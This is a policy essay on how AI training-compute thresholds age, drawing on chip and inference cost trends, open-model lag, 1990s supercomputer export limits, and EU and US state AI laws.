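Epoch AI divided the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49 per cent more performance each year after inflation, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. The price of a fixed amount of computing therefore fell by about a third a year, halving every 1.7 years. This is slightly faster than in 2006 to 2021, when Pilz and colleagues report that it halved about every two years.

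Performance per dollar improved by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Newer chips cost more but do far more work. For example, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well.

These figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach. They also leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot when running a finished model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6×. The fall in price per operation may therefore understate how fast AI is becoming cheaper to use.

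#### What a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs

A 2024 projection had the cost of training a model at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold falling from over $150 million to about $1 million by 2028. That would be a 150-fold fall in four years, or 3.5× a year, and chips have not become cheaper nearly that fast. If the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by 49 per cent a year, a training run that cost $150 million in early 2024 would cost about $50 million now and $30 million in 2028. At the top of Epoch AI's interval for that growth rate, it would still cost $20 million in 2028.

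A rough calculation from chip prices gives a similar answer. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on chips bought a peak speed of about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the chips last four years and training achieves 40 per cent of the peak, each dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A run at the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore still uses up about $23 million worth of chips, before the cost of networking, buildings, electricity and staff.

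The projection works much better for the cost of reaching a given ability than for the cost of a given number of operations. If better methods also cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, the cost of matching a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from $150 million to less than $400,000 by 2028. That run would use only about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold. Most small developers could therefore get the same ability far below the threshold, and a regulator who expected cheaper training to bring many of them up to it would be watching for them at the wrong level of compute.

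### The cost of using a model

The cost of using a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen faster than the price of chips. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly 5× to 10× a year, and price data up to November 2025 give the same range. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found a faster fall of about 13× a year since 2023, which means the cost halves about every three months. He tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

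In the best-known example, the cost of using AI fell much faster than average. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026) calculates in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the cost fell roughly 725-fold. At the average rate, it would have fallen less than 50-fold in that time.

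The cost of using AI has fallen for several reasons. Developers can train a small model to do what once took a large one, often by distillation. Engineers have found ways to produce each token with less computing, and chips have become cheaper. Newer models can also reach an answer in fewer steps. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of them in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Competition also lowers prices, without reducing the resources a model needs.

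Running the newest models has meanwhile become more expensive. The cost of running a leading model on a benchmark has risen by between 3× and 18× a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this cost will remain a problem, because companies pay for training once but somebody has to pay for long reasoning every time they use the model. Epoch AI replies that new abilities are expensive at first, but the cost of any particular ability soon falls. If using the first AI able to do some complicated job cost $50,000, a fall of 10× a year would bring the price to $500 after two years.

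Both are right, and the combination matters for a limit on training compute, which doesn't count longer running time. Running a model for longer is expensive at first, so only people with a lot of money or hardware can get the abilities that come from it. Barnett points out that if a dangerous amount of reasoning needed a large cluster, it might happen only in places that a government already monitored. At the rates above, that protection would last a year or two for any given ability.

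The fastest rates may not apply to the abilities that matter most. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. There may also be a size below which no model can handle long and varied tasks, however well its developers train it. For demanding work, a fall of 5× to 10× a year therefore seems a safer working figure than 13×.

### Copied weights and the lag of open models

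Pakistan spent six years getting a stolen centrifuge design to work, but someone who obtains a model's weights already has the finished product. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. He adds that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few can run it. A lack of tacit knowledge slowed Khan's customers, but it matters much less here because users don't need to know how the developers trained the model. They may still need considerable skill to do harm with it.

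Many companies deliberately publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight or open models. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Pilz and colleagues contrast open release with access through a company's own servers, where the company can refuse requests or withdraw a model later.

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well. Epoch AI has measured it in several ways, some of which appear in its *Open-weight models*.

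| What the test covers | Lag of open models | Published |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | about 3 months | October 2025 |
| General ability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that run on one gaming chip, on several tests | 6–12 months | August 2025 |

General benchmarks probably make open models look too good. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on eight benchmarks with private questions and by 4 to 6 months on nine with public questions. Developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are likely to be the better guide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before.

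The lag is longer for models that people can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. Larger open models have since fallen slightly further behind the best models, and they do worse on less familiar tests. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is a lag of about a year for models that run on a gaming chip, and 4 to 10 months for open models of any size.

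In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The best closed models had reached GLM-5.3's general level in cybersecurity only half a year earlier.

A limit on training compute would miss many of these models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a little more than a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4, from 2023. On Epoch AI's general scale of ability, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-4 scores 126. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 and, by a speculative estimate, took eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. A fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have applied to GPT-4 but not to a much more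 capable model released less than three years later.

Keeping weights secret slows this spread but doesn't stop it, because distillation needs only a model's outputs, which any paying customer can see. Tabarrok is less worried about open models, because the leading companies' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. That gives ordinary customers a good reason to stay with a leading company, but it matters less to somebody planning an attack, who may prefer a weaker model that no company can switch off.

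### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett asks which of these developments would stop governments from restraining AI if they later decided to. He considers a scheme based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Governments would limit training, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes the training limit less effective, but people could keep using existing models. He lists fifteen ways the scheme could become unworkable and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

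| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Possible | Ways of defeating chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; governments refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new chip production; distributed training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and longer running time; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can run and copy itself without human help |

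Everything in the last row is knowledge or files, which survive as long as any copy remains. But governments can change policies, and with enough effort they can find chips, because chips are physical objects.

The clearest contrast with nuclear technology is in proving that a dangerous capability has been given up. Inspectors could see the centrifuges that Libya gave up, but Barnett argues that a developer could delete a dangerous model and have no way to prove it. Training normally puts copies on many chips and saves earlier versions, and someone may have copied the model before any inspection began. He would therefore rather prevent such a model from being trained than try to control its use afterwards.

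Distributed training gets the middle rating because governments could respond to it, for example by lowering the size at which a cluster has to register. They would then have to track many more owners. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on training across separate sites, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. Barnett thinks controlling AI through computing would probably become infeasible if better methods let a single consumer chip train a catastrophically dangerous model.

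His ratings are judgements, and some look too hopeful. He rates a government's refusal to allow inspection as reversible, since a new government could change the policy. But by his own analysis, a refusal would make every hardware problem worse and might lead to a dangerous model. Some of that harm may be permanent, even if the government allows inspection five years later.

Barnett also accepts that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early. Because the same uncertainty means they might pay for controls they never need, he recommends starting with relatively cheap measures, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do.

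### Concentrated supply and scarce memory

Chips spread much more slowly than models. According to Barnett, a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a handful of companies supply the fast memory and the lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon). New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in relatively few large data centres, so a government would have far fewer places to monitor if it watched new training than if it watched everyone who uses a model.

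China's experience shows that catching up in chips is hard even with a great deal of money. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. It expects Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030 but thinks export controls limit the company's main ways of expanding.

Some chips get past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers sent about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That is about a twentieth of what buyers worldwide spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, but at late-2025 prices, $3 billion worth of chips in one cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. Barnett makes the same point about smaller countries, arguing that even if nearly all chips stay in places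 that governments can monitor, the rest may eventually be enough for a dangerous model.

Shortages slowed the spread of hardware in 2026. In June, Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were preparing large investments to relieve a memory shortage, and that Apple had raised its laptop and tablet prices by 20 per cent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI's chip-price figures end in 2025, so they don't include any price increases caused by these shortages.

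The shortage is relative to demand, since the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is still growing 2.5× a year. It probably hurts small buyers most, because large companies can reserve supplies. That would delay the access effect for people who want to train their own models, but it makes little difference to somebody who already owns a suitable chip and downloads an open model.

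## Computing limits in law, from supercomputer exports to AI statutes

Governments limited computing by law long before anyone proposed limiting AI training. From the early 1990s the United States required a licence to export computers above a stated speed, and it had to keep raising that speed as ordinary computers reached it. The dates and figures are public, so they are the best direct evidence of how quickly a numerical limit on computing goes out of date. The AI limits are newer, and legislators have mostly copied the same number from one law to the next.

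### Export limits from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The export rules rated computers by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas training compute is a total number of operations. American officials worried that fast computers would help other countries with nuclear weapons, encryption and military operations.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that export controls were simple at first, when the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms made nearly all of them. In 1996 the U.S. government began sorting countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy freely, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost nothing. Most of the later argument was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

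| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Who the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports in general |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
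| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |

Military buyers in Tier 3 had a lower limit than civilian buyers (2,000 MTOPS in 1996 and 6,500 in 1999) until the government merged the two limits in August 2000.

From 1992 to 2002 the limit rose about 970-fold, doubling almost once a year. The early figures aren't strictly comparable with the later ones, because they applied to many more countries. For civilian buyers in Tier 3 alone, the limit doubled about every 15 months between 1996 and 2002, but the increases were very uneven. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, and then two presidents raised it five times in thirty months. From July 1999 it doubled in less than eight months on average.

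If nobody had raised the limit, it would soon have covered ordinary computers. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limit many sales of office computers to China would have needed a licence. Intel's Itanium chip reportedly prompted the last rise in the table. A popular server with 32 of these processors ran at 190,000 MTOPS, and the government set the new limit at exactly that speed.

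A few old limits stayed in force. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS limit, dating from 1993, that decided which licence applications went through a special review. A separate anti-terrorism limit still stood at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 chip and a thousandth that of a slow desktop in 2004. The bureau converted it to the new unit without raising it.

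### Waiting for Congress

In November 1997, Congress made the limit harder to change. The clause it passed, *50 U.S.C. § 1211*, required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If one of several departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise the limit only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

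Computers were improving so fast that, after the six-month waiting period, each new notification level was out of date in the government's own view almost as soon as it took effect. In July 1999 President Clinton told Congress that he would raise the level to 6,500 MTOPS. On 1 February 2000, when the waiting period ended, his administration announced a further rise to 12,500. That level took effect on 14 August, and sixteen days later the administration announced a rise to 28,000.

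The delay also left two limits in force at once. From August 2000 a company could sell a 20,000-MTOPS computer to a Tier 3 country without a licence, but until February 2001 it still had to notify the government and give officials time to object.

In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days, and the 2002 increase took effect about two months after its announcement. International agreement took longer. The United States shares its basic control list with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that co-ordinates exports of arms and sensitive technology. The group revised the list in December 2002, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the United States took another year to raise its corresponding control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

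In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the export controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 statute required him to keep them. The House of Representatives voted narrowly against repeal in 2003.

### What the limit was tracking

Computers that were useful for designing weapons remained useful as the export limit rose. A House Select Committee chaired by Christopher Cox judged in 1999 that computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more could be useful in designing nuclear weapons, although designers did not strictly need them. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. By 2002 a Tier 3 country could buy a machine nearly a hundred times faster than the committee's figure without a licence. The limit's doubling time therefore shows how fast the government relaxed its controls to keep up with the market, rather than how fast the danger changed.

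The strongest criticism came from the GAO, the audit office of Congress. According to its *Export Controls* (1998), the government relaxed the limit in 1996 based on a Stanford University study that lacked support for its main conclusion, that the computers were too widely available to control. The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the computers. In February 2000, GAO testified that the terms officials used to justify the next increase in the limit, "widely available" and "uncontrollable", were not defined in law or regulation.

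By the end of 2000, GAO's auditors thought the whole system was ineffective. Their report, *Export Controls* (2000), noted that people had linked ordinary computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence limit for a single machine was 28,000. An Indian facility on the American blacklist was advertising a new cluster design. Raising the limit to 70,000 would not have solved the problem, since any buyer could add more machines.

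The administration argued that hardware was only part of what a weapons programme needed, that few countries could make good military use of fast computers, and that American firms needed sales to stay ahead. The argument has some merit, since simulating a nuclear explosion takes data from real tests, which few countries have. But the 1997 law required the President to assess every significant military use of the newly permitted machines and the effect on national security. The GAO found that his reports covered only some of the uses and did not explain the effect.

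Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticised the jump from 85,000 to 190,000 because it would let countries of concern buy computers that they had struggled to build. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, because raising the limit could do little harm if clusters had already made it useless. The most likely explanation is that clusters had weakened the limit but left it with some effect. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory had told the GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because its users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software did on a finished machine. A limit on finished machines could therefore still delay a weapons programme.

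Enforcement suffered too. In January 2002 an American official told Congress that about 700 inspections of exported computers were overdue, including some for machines no longer fast enough for the controls to cover.

### A better unit, eleven years late

Raising the threshold was quick compared with replacing the unit it was measured in. The Stanford study concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, but the United States did not replace it until April 2006.

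By then the old MTOPS formula could not separate the machines that mattered most from cheap ones. A vector computer applies one instruction to many numbers at a time, which makes it good at some demanding scientific work, but the formula treated it much like a group of ordinary processors with the same theoretical speed. The formula also counted short, simple operations that cheap chips could now perform for video and sound, which overstated the scientific ability of some machines by up to a factor of two.

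The new measure counts only 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75 of these weighted units, or about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for a non-vector one. The world's fastest computer had reached 92 trillion in early 2005. Officials chose the limit partly because Chinese institutions already had clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

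GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) concludes that the President's report on the new limit again failed to fully address all three requirements Congress had set in law.

MTOPS had defenders until the end, who thought that an imperfect common unit was better than none and that officials could adjust the number as machines improved. They were right that no obvious replacement existed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies had argued in 2001 that no single parameter could adequately measure a system's performance. But adjusting the number did not address clusters, just as changing the number in a limit on training compute does not address longer running time.

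### The federal line and the European line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American rule to use a compute threshold for AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. The order meant this figure as a starting point and told the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and update them regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before technology could make the threshold obsolete.

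A later Trump administration order set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" without specifying a numerical computing limit. The order left the definition to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The European Union set a limit ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This makes a loophole in the limit less serious than it would be if the rule relied on the limit alone.

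The EU AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for keeping the Act's computing threshold current. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without proposing a new law. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it, but does not specify when the threshold should change or whether it should go up or down.

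The Commission apparently still hadn't changed the threshold by early December 2026, after considering the matter for well over a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans that September. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had not committed to a change. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, but the amendments described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and national supervision.

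Bertuzzi also noted that the limit reflected the technology of 2023, although the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. The limit was thus more than two and a half years old by the time a developer could be punished for ignoring it.

Nobody knows exactly how many models are over the European threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The present total is probably higher, since Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research group GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to supervise a great many models or keep raising the threshold.

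The higher American threshold only postpones this problem. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a threshold ten times higher lasts only about 20 months longer. Crowell & Moring put the number of models above 10²⁶ at a handful today, and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would mean the number nearly doubles each year between 2027 and 2030.

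### Three states and one number

After the federal order lapsed, three states wrote its number into their own laws.

| Law | In force | Compute line | Revenue test | How the compute line can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year, for heavier duties | Yearly recommendations to the Legislature, which decides |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year | New legislation; a state office can make rules to carry out the Act |
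| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year, for heavier duties | New legislation |

California's law has the clearest duty of review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The state's register of official reports lists this duty with no end date (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The Department must consider federal and international thresholds, and comments from industry, academics and open-source developers. It must also prefer tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer determine before training starts whether the law will apply.

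A yearly review is frequent for legislation, but it won't produce a yearly change in the law. The Department stopped taking public comments for its first report on 1 June 2026, seven months before the deadline, and only the Legislature can act on the report's advice. SB 53 became law in late September 2025 and took effect the following January. If a bill to update it followed the same calendar in 2027, the new definition would apply from January 2028, nineteen months after comments closed. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would be about nine times bigger by then.

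In California, a model's compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later stages usually added little compute and outside developers might fine-tune the same model many times. That was sensible in 2024, but post-training has grown since then, and a total that left it out would probably go out of date faster than California's.

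New York gives officials more power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the Act. According to Alston & Bird, the office will also publish an annual report on AI safety, where it could say that the Act's computing limit is outdated. But the power to carry out a statute doesn't usually include changing a number in it, so the legislature would probably still have to approve a new limit.

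Adding a cost test to a computing limit can change how the limit ages. An earlier National Law Review account described New York's law as covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing also cost over $100 million. By the estimate given above, a run of 10²⁶ operations now costs about $50 million, so the two tests together would put the effective limit at about 2 × 10²⁶ operations today. That limit would rise each year as computing got cheaper. The law as described also covered distilled models. New York's final version, signed in March 2026, moved several key definitions closer to those in California's law, which has no cost test.

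Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois assigned administration of its law to the state's emergency management agency. The law's main addition is a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party. Its compute threshold is the same as the one in the federal order issued almost three years earlier. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would have become about 45 times bigger in that time.

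The revenue test can also go out of date. A critic quoted in Capitol News Illinois' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* argued that $500 million will soon be ordinary revenue for an AI company. If so, the heavier duties will apply to many mid-sized firms rather than a few very large ones, without any change to the law.

Matching definitions make compliance easier for developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports the three laws as the basis for a national standard. Uniformity also makes each limit harder to change, because a state that acts alone makes developers follow two definitions. Supercomputer export controls had a similar problem in 1993. The United States raised its limit under an agreement with Japan without Japan's consent, setting it at 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own limit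 only to 1,500.

### Raise the line or lower it?

The obvious remedy for an outdated export limit was to raise it. People who agree that an AI threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower a compute threshold and reasons to raise it. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a regulator who wants to keep covering that ability has to lower the threshold. But as computing gets cheaper, more developers, including small ones, can reach a fixed threshold, and supervising them all becomes expensive for them and for the state. That is a reason to raise it. A regulator may also raise it if experience shows that models just above it are fairly harmless. Heim and Koessler list better algorithms as another cause of small developers crossing the threshold, but cheaper chips and bigger budgets probably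 matter more, since a better algorithm does not lower the price of an operation.

The two aims diverge quickly. Suppose a legislature had set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 and wanted to update it three years later.

| Aim | Assumed yearly change | Line at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same distance below the largest training runs | Largest runs grow 4× | 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
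| Keep covering the same ability, slow estimate | Compute needed falls 3× | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Keep covering the same ability, Ho's best guess | Compute needed falls 10× | 10²² FLOP |

Even with the slow estimate, the higher line would be about 1,700 times the lower one after three years. Lowering the line that far would also be hard to defend. A run of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP uses up roughly $85,000 worth of chips at late-2025 prices, and one of 10²² FLOP about $2,300 worth. A university laboratory or small start-up could easily spend either amount, and with the line that low, the European rules would require it to evaluate its model for systemic risk and report serious incidents to Brussels.

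California's review clause largely settles the question by requiring the Department to recommend changes that keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As training runs grow, that implies a higher computing threshold. A model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2025 could then fall outside the law simply because newer models had overtaken it. This approach suits a law meant to reveal new abilities better than one meant to contain a known danger.

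In Europe, too, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and other experts also support revising the threshold, along with a procedure for developers to rebut the presumption that a model is risky. Such a procedure would reduce the harm from a threshold that covered too many models. The Commission did not want to tie the matter to its wider programme of simplifying digital rules.

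The French and German argument is close to the one American computer makers used in the 1990s. A government that raises a limit because its own firms have reached it is responding to the burden on those firms, and the danger may be as great as before. The case for raising the limit is stronger for AI than it was for supercomputers in one respect, because a model that was at the frontier in 2023 has now had years of public use and study. But evidence about particular models does not justify exempting every new model trained with the same amount of compute.

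AI developers also have less reason than the computer makers did to fight for a higher threshold. An export limit could block a sale, whereas the state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this light approach on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The difference in incentives may help explain why American presidents raised the export limit five times in thirty months, despite having to justify the changes to Congress, while the Commission has not changed its threshold, although it can do so on its own.

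Heavier duties would give companies more reason to care where the line falls. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of California's main remaining decisions. The state's newest proposals would make that choice less dependent on compute. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, announced recommendations in November for baseline safety standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing, and a power to order a dangerous model shut down. If the Legislature adopts them, small developers would have some duties even if the state raised the 10²⁶ line.

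## Comparing the two rates of decay

California, New York and Illinois all rely on a number that federal officials chose in 2023. The argument that such a number will go out of date much faster than the nuclear categories did has three premises:

1. Nuclear categories took decades to erode.
2. The resources needed for a given AI ability fall several-fold a year.
3. A boundary fails once the resources for the activity it restricts become cheap.

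If all three hold, a fixed AI list will fail sooner than its nuclear counterpart. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) takes roughly this view. It calls the speed of diffusion the key difference between the two technologies, because fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once somebody releases the weights. This comparison indicates which list would fail sooner, but not how much sooner.

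### How long a margin lasts

Suppose that with today's methods danger begins at D FLOP, that a rule forbids training above a lower limit L, and that better methods divide the compute needed for any ability by r each year. After t years, a dangerous model needs D/rᵗ FLOP. The limit fails when that figure falls to L. If m is the margin, D/L, then

t = ln(m) / ln(r)

With a tenfold margin and a fall of 3× a year, t is 2.303 / 1.099, or 2.1 years.

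| Fall in compute needed per year | Tenfold margin | Hundredfold margin | Thousandfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 9.3 years |
| 3× (the 2024 study of pre-training) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess for all training) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60× (Scher's weighted average) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

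At 2.23× a year, the first figure that Gundlach and colleagues gave, a tenfold margin lasts 2.9 years.

Because the formula uses logarithms, some large disagreements about the rate have little effect on how long a margin lasts. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that even 16× to 26× might be slightly high. A tenfold margin would last about seven months at 60× per year and about ten months at 16×.

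The margin is harder to estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a stated amount of compute. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵, and the other two at 10²⁷. If all four were aimed at the same danger, the gap between the strictest and the loosest would equal 6.3 years of change at 3× a year. The proposals may well differ in how much risk they accept, but part of the gap must come from not knowing where danger begins. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the researcher Sara Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so fast that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted". If the true margin is already below one, the limit has failed before it takes effect, whatever the rate.

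Three of the four proposals also set a lower line, at a hundredth of the banned level, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. A model that needs a banned training run today would therefore fall below this lower line in about four years at 3× a year, or two years at 10×.

The same arithmetic applies to the largest chip cluster that governments can safely ignore. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. They accept that this limit would have to shrink to a third of its size each year to give the same assurance if methods kept improving at the historical rate. The limit would reach a single chip in two and a half years, or in 14 months if methods improved tenfold a year.

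### The centrifuge as a halving time

The nearest nuclear equivalent of a falling compute requirement is the falling amount of electricity needed to enrich uranium. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU) for gaseous diffusion and about 50 for modern centrifuges. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, also puts the reduction at about fiftyfold, which is about 5.6 halvings.

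The first large centrifuge plant opened in about 1963. The world's last diffusion plant was at Paducah, Kentucky, according to World Nuclear News' *Paducah enrichment plant to be closed*, and Centrus Energy says the plant made reactor fuel until 2013. Spread over those fifty years, the saving amounts to a halving time of nearly nine years. By the formula above, a tenfold margin would have lasted about 29 years.

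The corresponding halving times for AI are 7.6 months at 3× a year and 3.6 months at 10×, so AI's margin seems to shrink 14 to 30 times faster. Those multiples are much less reliable than they look, because no company saw its requirement halve every nine years. A company's requirement stayed high as long as it kept its diffusion plant and dropped sharply, in a single step, if it switched to centrifuges.

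The end date also reflects business decisions more than technical possibility. American diffusion plants supplied all Western demand for enrichment until 1979, according to JAEA, and Urenco became the largest Western supplier only in 2008. A bomb-maker starting from nothing in the 1960s had no old plant to keep running, so had no such reason to stay with diffusion. AI estimates such as Scher's track the most efficient model so far, while the closure of Paducah marks when the slowest user abandoned diffusion.

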